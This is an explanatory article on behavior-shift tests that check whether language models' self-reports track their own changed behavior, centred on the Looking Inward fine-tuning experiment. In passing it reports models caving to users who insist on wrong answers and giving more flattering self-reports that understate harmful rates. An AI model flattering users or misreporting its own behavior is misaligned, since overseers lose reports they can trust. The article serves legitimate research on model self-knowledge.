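# Behavior-shift tests of language model self-reports

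## Why change a model's behavior before asking about it

A behavior-shift test is an experiment on a large language model, the kind of program that runs chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. The experimenter changes how the model responds to some class of prompts, measures the change, and then asks the model about its behavior. The answers may match the new behavior, the old behavior, or something in between. Researchers run these tests to find out whether a model's statements about itself depend on its own behavior or would be the same for any AI assistant.

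Self-reports are of practical interest because asking a model about its behavior takes little work. Developers normally learn how a model behaves by running evaluations, which are sets of test situations with scored outcomes, but these cover only a small part of what comes up in real use. Long tasks with tools are hard to set up and score. If a model's answers about whether it would lie under pressure were reliable, a developer could ask about situations that nobody can test.

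Object-level behavior is what a model does with a prompt, not what it says it would do. A self-report is any statement a model makes about its own behavior. A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way across situations, and experimenters measure it as a rate. For example, a model that drops a correct answer in 30 of 100 conversations where the user objects has a caving rate of 30%.

### Three ways to change behavior

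A language model turns a prompt into a response through many layers of arithmetic. The model's weights are the fixed numbers in that arithmetic, often billions of them, and its activations are the intermediate results for a particular prompt. An experimenter can change the weights, the activations or the prompt.

Fine-tuning changes the weights. The experimenter takes a finished model and trains it further on a fairly small set of examples. To produce a taste for risk, for instance, the examples might offer a sure sum against a larger gamble, with the gamble always the recorded answer. Adjusting every weight takes a lot of memory, so many researchers train a LoRA adapter instead (the name is short for low-rank adaptation). This is a small trainable add-on to weights that otherwise stay frozen. In the notation of Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions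 for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, a layer with a weight matrix W of d rows and k columns normally turns an input x into Wx. With the adapter it computes

h = (W + (α/r)BA)x

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and α is a scaling constant. Training touches only A and B, which hold r(d + k) numbers against dk in the full matrix. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 and the smallest possible rank, r = 1, that means 8,192 trainable numbers in place of about 16.8 million.

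Activation steering changes a model's behavior without changing its weights. While the model runs, the experimenter adds a fixed vector, the steering direction, to the activations at a chosen layer. One common way to find this direction is to contrast examples. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, ran a model on prompts that carry a behavior and on neutral prompts, recorded the activations just before the response began, and took the difference between the two averages. Fine-tuning can have a similar effect to steering. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found that what single-layer LoRA adapters add to a model's activations lies almost entirely along one direction, much as a steering vector would.

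A system prompt is text that a developer places before the conversation, and the model reads it as it does any other input. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) used one to present a story about a moral quarrel as either the user's own or someone else's, because a model inclined to flattery judges the user's conduct more kindly. They also used system prompts to give the user a role, such as a profession, and tested whether the role switched the model between refusing a request and complying.

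### Four kinds of self-report

The narrowest kind is self-prediction, in which a model predicts something about its response to one prompt. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) put a prompt inside a question. The prompt might be an unfinished sentence about the summits of a mountain, and the question would ask for the second character of the model's response to it. They then ran the prompt alone in a separate conversation. If the model continues with "Fuji", the correct prediction is "u". They asked for a property of the response because a model could reproduce the response itself by ignoring the question and continuing the prompt.

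Other questions are about a rate over many situations. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) described a type of situation and asked the model in how many cases out of 100 it would take a certain action. The answer is a report about a disposition, which may require a different ability. Blandfort and Pawar conjecture that a model represents the properties of its next response while producing it, whereas a rate across hundreds of situations does not appear in any single run.

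A trait rating describes a general quality with a word or a number. Bozoukov and colleagues asked models to rate their attitude to risk from 0 (completely averse) to 100 (completely seeking), and asked others how secure the code they write is. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, collected harmfulness ratings from models that fine-tuning had made harmful. Ratings are easy to collect but hard to check, since no run of the model can establish that its true harmfulness is 70. An experimenter can, however, check whether the rating goes up when the behavior gets worse.

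Finally, a model can explain what influenced an answer. Guo and colleagues planted a hint in a multiple-choice question and asked the model whether its answer would change without it. Rerunning the question without the hint shows whether the explanation was right. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) distinguishes such causal reports, which are about what caused a specific behavior, from reports of a model's general properties.

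### Why a correct answer proves little

Suppose someone asks an ordinary chat assistant whether it would help a stranger write a computer virus. It says it would not, and a test confirms that it refuses. The report is correct, but the model needed no information about itself to produce it, because its training data contains plenty of text about AI assistants, and most assistants refuse such requests. This general knowledge is a generic prior. Kutsyk and Zieliński note that models tend to fall back on stock claims about being helpful and harmless when asked vague questions about themselves.

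Apparent self-knowledge has been explained away before. Comsa and Shanahan reported that a model could identify its own sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are, after writing a sentence. But *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) recounts that a model generally reports a low temperature after following an instruction to write a "factual" sentence. The instruction alone would be enough to suggest that answer. Song and colleagues later found that models predict their own temperature no better than they predict other models', according to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026). *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) found a similar result for grammar. It compared 21 open models' stated judgments about language with the probabilities they assign to sentences, without fine-tuning the models. A model's judgments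 fit its own probabilities no better than they fit other models' probabilities, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

Blandfort and Pawar made the broadest comparison. They tested nine models on nine evaluations, with subjects ranging from demographic bias to lying under pressure and blackmail. They entered three of the models twice, with step-by-step reasoning on and off, for a total of twelve entries. Each evaluation is split into conditions. In the evaluation of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), each condition is an exam subject, and its rate is how often the model abandons a correct answer after the user insists on a different one. The model predicts a rate for every condition, and the score is the correlation between predicted and measured rates. A correlation of +1 means that the two rise and fall exactly in step, and 0 means no relation.

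| What the question contained | Whose behavior it asked about | Correlation with the tested model's behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | The tested model's own | +0.04 |
| Description of the situation | AI agents in general | +0.16 |
| Exact test items | The tested model's own | +0.24 |
| Exact test items | AI agents in general | +0.28 |
| Exact test items | Other models, each asked about itself (average) | +0.35 |

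Direct self-report is nearly useless here. When asked how often it would cave on each exam subject, Llama-3.3-70B answered 0% every time. Including the exact test items in the question helps, but little of the improvement comes from asking the model about itself, because asking about AI agents in general with the same items works just as well. The generic question did slightly better (+0.28 against +0.24), but the paired difference of −0.03 is within the noise (95% confidence interval −0.10 to +0.03).

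The +0.35 comes from averaging several models' answers, which cancels individual errors, so part of that lead may come from the averaging itself. A fairer comparison scores each model's answers separately against every model's behavior. The answers fit the behavior of the model that gave them at +0.27 and the behavior of other models at +0.25. Asking about "you" did consistently make the answers more flattering. On evaluations where a high rate is harmful, the rates in direct self-reports were 15 percentage points lower than in the same reports about a generic agent.

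These results don't show that the models have no self-knowledge. On factual knowledge, models find the same subjects hard. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the reliable variation was specific to the model, so there was almost nothing that a model could predict only through self-knowledge. After they removed what the other models' average behavior could predict, self-predictions with the exact items still carried a small signal (+0.12, interval +0.05 to +0.20), though a model could also produce that signal by reading the items well. The more basic problem is that when a model behaves like its peers, self-knowledge and a generic prior lead to the same answer, so accuracy can't show which one the model used.

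### The logic of the shift test

One remedy is to bring in a rival predictor, as Blandfort and Pawar did. Binder and colleagues did it too, with a second model that they fine-tuned on the first one's behavior. The verdict then depends on how good the rival is. A shift test makes the model's own earlier behavior the comparison:

1. Run the model on a set of prompts and record the responses. This is the old behavior.
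2. Change the behavior by fine-tuning, steering or a system prompt, without supplying any example of a self-report about the new behavior.
3. Run the same prompts again and record the new behavior. Keep the prompts on which old and new differ. These are the changed items, and only they can show which behavior a report describes.
4. Ask the changed model about itself in fresh conversations, so that it has none of its own responses in front of it to read off.
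5. Compare each report with both records.

Training one model to gamble doesn't change how AI assistants in general behave, so a self-report based on general knowledge of assistants should stay the same. Suppose a model picks the safe option in 80 of 100 choices and, when asked, estimates 80. Fine-tuning then lowers the true figure to 10. If the model still answers 80, the result is called lag. Either its earlier answer did not depend on its own behavior, or its answers no longer do. If the answer drops to near 10, the report is tracking the change.

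The argument requires the new behavior to be unusual among models. If fine-tuning makes the model behave more like other models, a generic self-report will become more accurate without changing, and this can be mistaken for the model tracking its own behavior.

This method is also limited because the data that caused the shift may reveal the new behavior, whatever unusual behavior is chosen. A model trained on a thousand gambles could have learned from those examples that it is a gambler. A change in its self-report can therefore be an inference from training data and need not involve any access to the model's present workings.

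*Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) shows both the strength of the test and this weakness. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini to choose on behalf of 100 characters, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo. Each character weighed five attributes, which for Macbeth included ceiling height and floor area. The researchers drew the weights at random between −100 and +100, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones, and the models could not infer his preferences from common sense. The training data held 50 choices per character and never stated a weight. After fine-tuning, the weights that the models reported correlated with the weights behind their choices at .54 for GPT-4o and .50 for GPT-4o-mini. When the models answered the same questions before fine-tuning, the correlations were .10 and −.01.

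Changing the model's behavior first cleanly rules out the generic prior as the source of its self-reports, but not the training data. Plunkett and colleagues estimated the weights a fine-tuned model was using by having it make 50 new choices per character and fitting a simple statistical model to them. The fine-tuning data also contained 50 choices per character, so the weights could be extracted from that data too. They accept that fine-tuning may have instilled accurate reporting as a side effect, without the model introspecting.

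Models can put into words what their training data only implies. Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning, and it works for subjects that have nothing to do with the model. For example, Wang and colleagues studied a task in which a model is trained on distances and directions between known cities and a "City 12345", and can then name the real city. Their explanation is that fine-tuning often pushes the model toward one general concept. In a model trained to make safe choices, the words closest to the learned direction included "cautious" and "lowering". Such a push could plausibly change both the model's choices and the word it picks to describe itself, without either depending on the other.

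How much the limit matters depends on how the experimenter changed the model's behavior. Steering at test time gives the model no new training examples to infer from, while a system prompt may state the new behavior outright in the same conversation as the question. For fine-tuning, Binder and colleagues tried to reduce the limit's effect by training on responses from a different model. This also changed behavior on prompts outside the training set, in ways that were unlikely to be fully predictable from those responses. They call the resulting evidence indirect.

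## How to score a report against old and new behavior

For each prompt, a shift test records the model's old behavior, its new behavior and its report. An error in either record of behavior will make the report look more or less accurate than it is.

### Measuring the behavior twice

Binder and colleagues recorded behavior in the simplest way, by running each prompt once at temperature 0, where a model always picks its most probable next word. The experimenter has to record the property that the self-report question is about, which may stay the same when the response changes. If a model used to continue a list of countries with "Mongolia" and now continues it with "Portugal", the second character is still "o", so that prompt is not a changed item for a question about second characters. For explanations, the experimenter records a pair of responses. Guo and colleagues ran each question with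 and without the planted hint, and counted the behavior as unchanged only if both answers were the same as before.

At higher temperatures, a model's responses vary by chance. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, therefore starts with a null test, which compares two samples from the same unchanged model. Kaplan cites an earlier comparison of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in which the same version of a model disagreed with itself 2.8% and 7.0% of the time. At 7%, about 7 prompts in 100 would look changed even though the model had not. Reports on those prompts will match "old" and "new" behavior about equally often, which makes real tracking or real lag look weaker. Rewording the questions adds less precision than it seems to, because answers to rewordings of one question tend to agree. Kaplan wrote 30 questions about each of two dispositions,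 with six wordings of each question, and therefore counted 30 independent observations per disposition rather than 180.

An average can also hide a shift. Kaplan fine-tuned two models on medical advice, varying the share of subtly harmful advice from none to all, and used training on correct advice as the comparison. In a preliminary run, the average over seven dimensions of alignment did not move, although two of the dimensions clearly did. Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026), in *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, measured the shift separately in each of 13 safety categories:

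Δe(c) = e(c) after fine-tuning − e(c) before fine-tuning

Here e(c) is the average score an AI judge gave the model's responses in category c, on a scale from 1 to 5 where higher scores mean more harmful compliance. Yoshida and colleagues then trained an add-on module that makes a fine-tuned model describe how its behavior has changed, for instance whether it has become riskier in that category. This is harder than an ordinary self-report because the right answer depends on the old behavior as well as the new.

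Re-elicitation, the second measurement of behavior, has to come after all training is finished. Blandfort and Pawar found that even training a model to predict its own behavior changes that behavior. The behavior measurement and the self-report also have to use the same settings. In Kaplan's experiment, Qwen3.5-9B reasoned step by step before answering, and its behavior looked normal when three-quarters of its training advice was harmful and changed only at 90%. With reasoning switched off, the same model got steadily worse as the harmful share rose. If an experimenter measured behavior with reasoning on and asked for the self-report with reasoning off, that difference alone could produce a mismatch.

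Asking for the report in a fresh conversation also keeps it from influencing the behavior being measured. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, kept their questionnaires and tasks separate because a model that has just described itself as cautious may act cautiously as a result. Some reports will be unusable. In Binder and colleagues' experiments, models without training in self-prediction refused about half of the questions about their hypothetical behavior. The researchers dropped prompts where the behavior was unusable but counted unusable reports as wrong, so that a model couldn't distort its score by answering selectively.

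### Counting matches

For a prompt x, let b0(x) be the old behavior, b1(x) the new behavior and r(x) the report. With N prompts in total, three numbers summarize the result:

new-behavior score = (number of prompts where r(x) = b1(x)) / N

old-behavior score = (number of prompts where r(x) = b0(x)) / N

tracking share = n_new / (n_new + n_old)

In the last formula, n_new is the number of changed items on which the report matches the new behavior, and n_old is the number on which it matches the old. These scores are only ways to tally matches, and the field has no established standard for them. Guo and colleagues call their versions of the first two "Self" and "Orig". Binder and colleagues compare accuracy against the new and old behavior on changed items only.

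Consider an invented test with 100 prompts, 40 of them changed items.

| Prompts | Number | Report matches new behavior | Report matches old behavior | Report matches neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 60 | 48 | 48 | 12 |
| Changed | 40 | 22 | 10 | 8 |
| All | 100 | 70 | 58 | 20 |

The new-behavior score is 70% and the old-behavior score is 58%. The 48 correct reports on unchanged prompts count toward both scores, so the 12-point gap comes entirely from the changed prompts (22 − 10 = 12) and depends on how many there are. If only 5 of the 100 prompts had changed, the gap would be just 5 points even if the model had reported the new behavior on all 5. The tracking share, which is 22/32 or 69% here, doesn't shrink just because fewer prompts changed.

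With so few changed items, 69% is weak evidence. Guo and colleagues use the exact McNemar test, which here calculates how often a fair coin would split 32 tosses at least as unevenly as 22 to 10. That would happen about 5% of the time, right at the conventional limit for statistical significance.

The tracking share also leaves out reports that match neither behavior. Suppose a model's reports match the new behavior on 3 changed items, the old behavior on 1 and neither on 36. Its tracking share is 75%, higher than in the worked example, even though only 3 of its 40 reports are correct. The number of "neither" reports therefore has to appear next to the share.

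### When one answer is usually right

Suppose the questions in the worked example were about the second character of the response, and after the shift this character was "a" on 24 of the 40 changed items. Someone who always answered "a" would be right on 60% of them. The model was right on 22 of 40, or 55%. Binder and colleagues use this constant-answer baseline throughout and count a model as failing if it doesn't beat it.

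Answering "a" on every item can still produce a high tracking share. This constant answer matches the new character on 24 changed items, and the old character was different on all of them. If the old character was "a" on 6 of the other 16, the constant answer has a tracking share of 24/30, or 80%, compared with the model's 69%. If a model started to answer "a" everywhere, that might reflect a real change in its habits, but it would not require any information about the model's response to a particular prompt.

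Scoring changed and unchanged answers separately reveals when a model gives the same report every time. Guo and colleagues compute one accuracy score for questions where removing the hint changes the model's answer and another for questions where it doesn't. A model that always reports "unchanged" gets zero on the first score.

A related problem is that fine-tuning can make a model's responses less varied, and so easier to predict. Entropy is a standard measure of variety:

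H = −Σ p_i log2 p_i

where p_i is the share of responses with property i. If four second characters are equally common, H is 2 bits, and a constant guess is right 25% of the time. If fine-tuning makes one of them account for 70% and leaves 10% for each of the others, H falls to about 1.36 bits, and a constant guess is right 70% of the time. Self-predictions could then improve without any gain in self-knowledge. Binder and colleagues dealt with this by discarding test items until the most common answer was equally common before and after the shift, and then scoring the remaining items. Matching the variety in this way rules out the explanation that the model has only become more predictable.

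### Rates and ratings

A reported rate will seldom match a measured rate exactly, so counting matches makes little sense. The experimenter can compare the two changes instead:

slope = (R1 − R0) / (B1 − B0)

B0 and B1 are the measured rates before and after the shift, and R0 and R1 are the reported ones. In the earlier example of a model that learns to gamble, its rate of safe choices fell from 80 to 10 in 100. The main outcomes then look like this:

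| Outcome | Measured rate | Reported rate | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking | 80 → 10 | 80 → 10 | 1 |
| Partial updating | 80 → 10 | 80 → 45 | 0.5 |
| Lag | 80 → 10 | 80 → 80 | 0 |
| Report changes alone | 80 → 80 | 80 → 10 | Undefined |

Lag is one form of dissociation, since the behavior changes without the report. When only the report changes, the slope is undefined because it divides by the change in behavior, which is zero. The tracking share can't be computed either, because behavior didn't change on any item. A test that may produce this outcome needs a direct measure of how far the report moved. The slope is also unreliable when shifts are very small. If behavior moves by 2 points and the report by 4, the slope is 2, but both changes may be noise.

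The slope can't show whether a report is accurate, because constant errors cancel out. A model whose true rate falls from 70 to 30, and which reports 55 and then 15, has a slope of 1 even though both reports are 15 points too low. Blandfort and Pawar measure accuracy with the mean absolute error, which is the average size of the miss, and the signed bias, which is the average of predicted minus measured rates. The signed bias is negative when a model understates its rates on average.

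They also estimate a noise ceiling for each correlation between predicted and measured rates. This is the correlation a perfect predictor would reach, given the sampling error in the measured rates. A correlation of 0.3 is poor if the ceiling is 0.95 but respectable if it is 0.4.

Trait ratings are also hard to score because they share no unit with behavior. Nothing determines how many points a self-rating for risk should rise when a model turns over three more cards in a gambling game. Kocielnik and colleagues, who steer activations, compare each effect with the effects of random vectors. They apply each steering direction once forward and once backward and call the difference in output the swing. They do the same with eight random directions at the same strength, then divide the swing by the standard deviation of the random swings. An effect counts if it lies more than 3.5 of these standard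 deviations from the random average, in the intended direction. If a direction moves the questionnaire by 8 of these units and the gambling by 1, it has changed the report but not the behavior. If both move by 8, both have moved far more than a random direction would have moved them, but this doesn't show how much the rating should change for a given change in behavior.

A slope of 0.5 can mean that a model updated its reports fully in half the situations or halfway in all of them. For example, two models' caving rates might both fall from 80% to 20% in each of ten situations. The first model reports 20% for five situations and still reports 80% for the other five, while the second reports 50% for all ten. Both have an average report of 50% and a mean absolute error of 30 points. But the first model's reports are exactly right in the five situations where it updated, and a developer who knew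 which those were could rely on them. The second model's reports all move in the right direction, but each is 30 points too high.

A plot of the individual reports distinguishes the two models because the first model's reports form two clusters and the second's form one. When reports are words or letters, a single answer can't fall halfway between the old and new behavior, so the experimenter has to ask each question many times at a higher temperature. The answers will then either match the new behavior nearly always on some items and nearly never on others, or switch between old and new on every item.

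### Other explanations for the score

A low tracking share may only mean that the model has lost the ability to answer questions about itself. Binder and colleagues noticed that self-prediction broke down when they used many more than 1,000 examples to shift a model's behavior. Their early tests suggested that mixing in some self-prediction examples would reduce the damage, but they left those examples out to keep the design simple. Comparing accuracy on the unchanged prompts before and after the shift helps check for this problem. In the worked example, the model was right on 48 of 60 (80%) after the shift. If it was right on about as many of the same prompts before, it has kept the ability, and its errors on changed prompts need another explanation. If it was right on 58 before, much of what looks like lag may be a general loss of that ability.

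A high score can also have another explanation. The new behavior may be what anyone would have expected, in which case even the model from before the shift could predict it. Guo and colleagues test for this by scoring the explanations of a model without the additional training against the behavior of the model that received it. In the worked example, if the unshifted model's reports matched the new behavior on 20 of the 40 changed items, the shifted model's 22 would not show that its reports had changed with its behavior. If the unshifted model's reports matched on only 5, the shifted model's reports have moved toward the new behavior.

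A model's self-reports could still have changed because of information in the training data. To test this, an experimenter can fine-tune a second model on the same data and have it predict the first model's new behavior. If it predicts that behavior as well as the first model does, the data is enough to explain the reports. Guo and colleagues used a variant of this control to check whether the new behavior had merely become easier to explain. They trained a copy of the original model on the shifted model's behavior and on correct explanations of it. The copy explained that behavior less well than the shifted model did.

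An advantage over a second model does not prove introspection, though. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* points out that two models can differ in training data and in how they learn, and that these differences might produce the advantage without any introspection. Binder and colleagues partly answered this by training pairs of models to predict each other, so that greater general ability could not explain an advantage held by both. According to *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Song and colleagues found that models predict other models better the more similar they are, and predict themselves no better than this pattern would suggest, given that every model is most similar to itself. The strictest comparison is therefore with a near-copy, such as the one Guo and colleagues trained.

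A much simpler rival is a classifier given only the prompt. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) shows why it is needed by re-examining an experiment in which a model reads a claim that contradicts a fact it knows, for example that Rome is the capital of France. The model has to predict a label, derived from its own activations, for how strongly the known fact or the false claim prevails. A simple classifier trained on the input representations of just two words, such as "France" and "Rome", did as well as the model or better, so success at this task does not establish that the model knows its own internal states. For Gemma-3-27B, the classifier was right 57% of the time on one measure and 50% on the other, while the model scored 48% and 42%. In a shift test, the classifier would learn to predict the new behavior from the text of the prompts. If it is as accurate as the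 model's reports, their accuracy is no evidence that the model has access to anything internal.

Finally, the shift may have made the model more like other models, so that generic reports fit it better. Blandfort and Pawar correct for this by subtraction. Suppose that after fine-tuning, the correlation between a model's reports and its behavior rises from 0.20 to 0.40, while the correlation between other models' average behavior and this model's behavior rises from 0.50 to 0.65. The average doesn't use the model's reports, so its gain of 0.15 can only come from the model's behavior becoming more typical. Subtracting that from the reports' gain of 0.20 leaves 0.05 that might reflect self-knowledge.

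The subtraction is only a rough correction, because correlations are not additive. It can also overstate a small gain. When a model's behavior becomes less typical, the correction is negative, so subtracting it makes the gain bigger. In one of Blandfort and Pawar's cases, a raw gain of 0.04 became 0.135. It is safest to report both gains along with the difference.

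## Self-prediction after a model is trained to imitate another

The first major behavior-shift experiment appeared in *Looking Inward*, which Binder and colleagues released as a preprint in October 2024 and published in revised form at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. They first trained their main model, GPT-4o, on tens of thousands of examples to answer questions about its own responses. They then changed how it responded by training it on another model's responses, and asked it the same kinds of questions again. It would not have been surprising if its answers had lagged behind the change, because all the examples in the first round of training described the old behavior.

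### The three stages

In the first stage, Binder and colleagues trained GPT-4o on about 30,000 questions about its own responses, each with the correct answer. The prompts came from six datasets, including unfinished Wikipedia sentences, lists of countries, science questions, and business decisions in which one option makes more money. Some questions asked for a particular character or word of the response. Others were yes-or-no questions, such as whether GPT-4o would choose the more wealth-seeking option, or whether its answer to a multiple-choice question would be one of two given letters. On six other datasets, this training raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 32.6% to 49.4%. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model trained on the same questions and answers about GPT-4o, reached only 36.6%.

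In the second stage, the researchers changed the behavior of the self-predicting GPT-4o by fine-tuning it on 1,000 responses by Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The examples contained only prompts and responses, with no questions about GPT-4o or its behavior. The researchers used another model's responses rather than random text so that the new behavior would still make sense and be about as complex as the old, but they didn't need GPT-4o to copy Claude closely.

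In the third stage, the researchers asked the model to predict its own behavior on held-out prompts where that behavior had changed. "Old behavior" means GPT-4o's behavior after the first stage, because self-prediction training also shifts behavior slightly. Blandfort and Pawar later measured this side effect in other models.

The preprint illustrates the procedure with the task of naming the next country in the list "France, Japan, Portugal". Before the second stage, GPT-4o answered "Somalia", so the correct prediction for the second character of its answer was "o". Afterwards it answered "China", so the correct prediction became "h". The illustration also includes Claude's response "Korea", but this answers a different prompt in the training data. GPT-4o therefore never saw "China" or "h" as the answer for this list. If it had only stored facts about its old behavior, it would still predict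 "o".

### Results on the changed items

After the second stage, GPT-4o's predictions matched its new behavior on 35.4% of the changed items and its old behavior on 21.7%. The table gives the results for five properties. The last column is 100% minus both match rates.

| Property | Matches new behavior | Matches old behavior | Matches neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| First word | 43.6% | 22.5% | 33.9% |
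| Second character | 33.8% | 23.7% | 42.5% |
| Third character | 24.9% | 18.3% | 56.8% |
| Ethical stance (yes/no) | 76.0% | 24.0% | 0% |
| Among given options (yes/no) | 66.4% | 33.6% | 0% |
| Average of properties | 35.4% | 21.7% | 42.9% |

The subtraction works only if the old and new answers differ on every item, and the yes/no questions offer a way to check this. If the two answers were the same on some items, a correct prediction there would count toward both columns and a wrong one toward neither, so the columns would add up to 100% only by coincidence. They add up to exactly 100% for both yes/no properties in GPT-4o, and again in GPT-4 and Llama. The old and new answers evidently exclude each other, which means that about 43% of GPT-4o's predictions matched neither behavior. (The average is also well below the 49% that the five rows alone would give for new behavior, so it must include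 other properties or weight these five unequally.)

Among the predictions that matched one of the two behaviors, 62% matched the new one, so the predictions tracked the change, but with many errors. Most of the errors probably have little to do with the shift, since GPT-4o got about half of its self-predictions wrong even before it. The changed items may also be unusually hard. If a prompt's answer changed after 1,000 examples, the old and new answers were probably almost equally likely before, and the old answer may still be the model's second choice. This could explain some of the matches with the old behavior. Others could be chance, because a few letters are very common in second position.

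The three largest gaps in the table also have the simplest alternative explanations. On the two yes/no properties, GPT-4o's predictions match its new behavior more often than its old behavior by 52 and 33 points, but always giving the same answer can produce a large gap on such questions. For example, GPT-4o might have begun to choose one kind of option more often and to say "no" more often when asked about that choice. On the first word, where the gap is 21 points, GPT-4o could score well by ignoring the question and starting to respond to the prompt. That would not be enough to predict the second or third character, where the gaps are 10 and 7 points.

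Less varied responses do not explain the result. The scores barely changed after Binder and colleagues adjusted for them, at 36.3% for new behavior and 21.3% for old. The gap narrowed for ethical stance (69.4% against 30.6%) and grew slightly for the third character.

GPT-4 gave a similar result. Its predictions matched the new behavior 33.6% of the time and the old behavior 12.2% of the time, although more than half matched neither. Llama's results were less consistent. On average, its predictions matched the new behavior more often than the old (30.4% to 19.5%), but on the multiple-choice question about given options they matched the old behavior 69.6% of the time. The researchers describe the results for GPT-3.5 as weaker too, but their chart for that model repeats its accuracies before and after self-prediction training, so there are no usable numbers for the shift.

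The experiment lacked two controls. The researchers did not train a second model on Claude's 1,000 responses to test whether it could predict GPT-4o's new behavior, though they argue plausibly that it would fail. They also did not compare GPT-4o's predictions from before the second stage with its later behavior, so some of the 35.4% may not reflect any change in the reports. Guo and colleagues made that comparison in later work, which found that explanations trained on old behavior can follow new behavior.

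Larger amounts of new training destroyed self-prediction, so the experiment needed enough to change the model's responses but not so much that it erased the skill from the first stage. A developer who had taught a model to predict itself could easily undo that work in the next round of training, because ordinary fine-tuning often uses far more than 1,000 examples.

### Self-simulation

Binder and colleagues suggest that a model predicts itself by self-simulation, which means working out its response internally and then reading a property off it. For the list of countries, the steps would be:

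1. The model receives the question about the second character, with the list of countries inside it.
2. Its earlier layers compute the response that it would give to the list alone, "China".
3. Its later layers compute the second character of that response, and the model outputs "h".

The model would have to do all of this in a single forward pass, which is one run through its layers, because the researchers did not let it reason in writing before it answered. The task would have been much easier if the model could have written down "China" and copied the second letter.

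Self-simulation would explain why a model's self-reports change with its behavior even without training on new reports. Fine-tuning on Claude's responses changes the result of step 2 from "Somalia" to "China", and step 3 then extracts the letter from the new result. The model has no separate description of itself that could go out of date. But it would still need the ability to extract a letter, which heavy fine-tuning might destroy.

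The best evidence for this mechanism comes from tests without a behavior shift. Suppose a model asked to name an animal says "cat" 60% of the time, "bear" 30% and "bat" 10%. If it simulates its own range of responses, it should predict "a" as the second character 70% of the time. Binder and colleagues sampled responses and predictions 20 times per prompt and measured the average gap between the two sets of probabilities. Self-prediction training reduced this gap from 23.0 to 8.7 percentage points for Llama, while a GPT-4o trained to predict Llama had a gap of 21.3. The training examples contained only the most likely answer to each question, so Llama could not have copied the other probabilities from them. On questions about ethical stance, however, Llama's gap after self-prediction training was 25.3 points, larger than GPT-4o's gap of 19.5 when predicting Llama.

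Self-simulation also fits the models' failures. GPT-4o correctly predicted the first word of its response 61.6% of the time, the second word 15.1% and the third 8.6%. A model that has to simulate three words before it can answer has more to compute in the same number of layers. In earlier experiments, most models failed to beat the constant-answer baseline when a property depended on a long response, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write, or whether their review of a film would be positive. They failed even without a shift in behavior, so a shift test on such properties would show nothing.

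Self-prediction training did not significantly improve GPT-4o's performance on three tests that would matter far more to a developer than predicting the second letter of a country. In one, a test of sycophancy, the model had to predict whether it would change an answer if the user replied, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" In the other two, it had to predict whether a user's stated opinion would sway its answer and whether its answer would be correct. All scores on these tests, with and without training, were between 47% and 55%.

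All of this evidence is indirect, because the researchers did not examine the model's activations to see whether "China" appears in the middle layers before "h". They call the mechanism speculative.

### Is the hypothetical question only a rephrased prompt?

The researchers also presented their work on the online forum LessWrong, in *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, where two readers doubted that the models were reporting on themselves. The readers suggested that training may simply teach the model to ignore the opening words of a self-prediction question, such as "If you got asked this question". The model would then treat "What would be the second letter of your response?" as "What is the second letter of the next country in this list?"

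The rephrased question doesn't mention the model. Answering it takes two steps of reasoning, but so does naming the mother of the 42nd US president without first writing "Bill Clinton", which isn't introspection. On this view, GPT-4o's advantage over Llama is expected, because a model's answer to a slightly rephrased prompt is more likely to match its original answer than a different model's answer is.

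The researchers first replied that models do poorly on these questions before training, which would be strange if the questions were just rephrasings. One of the critics answered that untrained models may try to do something more complicated with the hypothetical and get confused. Many of the untrained models' errors were also refusals to answer, which is a simpler reason to discount the reply. In the same discussion, the researchers report that models do much better when they only have to reproduce a response. GPT-3.5, for example, could do this fairly well but struggled to extract a property. The main difficulty may therefore be step 3, which has nothing to do with the self.

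The researchers also replied that the model can't succeed by repeating its response. If it would continue "Laos, Peru, Fiji" with "Honduras", it has to answer "o", the second letter. The critics accepted this but saw it as one extra step of calculation. The researchers agreed that the words "if you were asked" may not matter.

The better argument is that the answer depends on the model being predicted. Any capable model with the relevant training data can work out that Bill Clinton's mother was Virginia Kelley, but no fact about the world makes Honduras the next country after Fiji. A second model can't derive that answer even from many examples of the first model's behavior. In one series of runs, GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama leveled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples, while Llama predicted itself with 48.5% accuracy.

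The researchers added that even self-simulation can produce true and informative statements. People can learn about their values by imagining what they would do in a moral dilemma. Similarly, if a model works out that it would recommend subscription fees and reports that this is the wealth-seeking option, it has said something true about its own tendencies. Simulating its answer to a question about the capital of France would reveal nothing particular to the model.

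The shift experiment is evidence against the idea that GPT-4o was repeating stored facts about its old behavior. It can't show whether the model simulates itself or just answers a rephrased question, because either way it would output "h" after the shift. The similarity objection in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* also still applies, since the changed GPT-4o resembles itself more closely than it resembles its earlier version.

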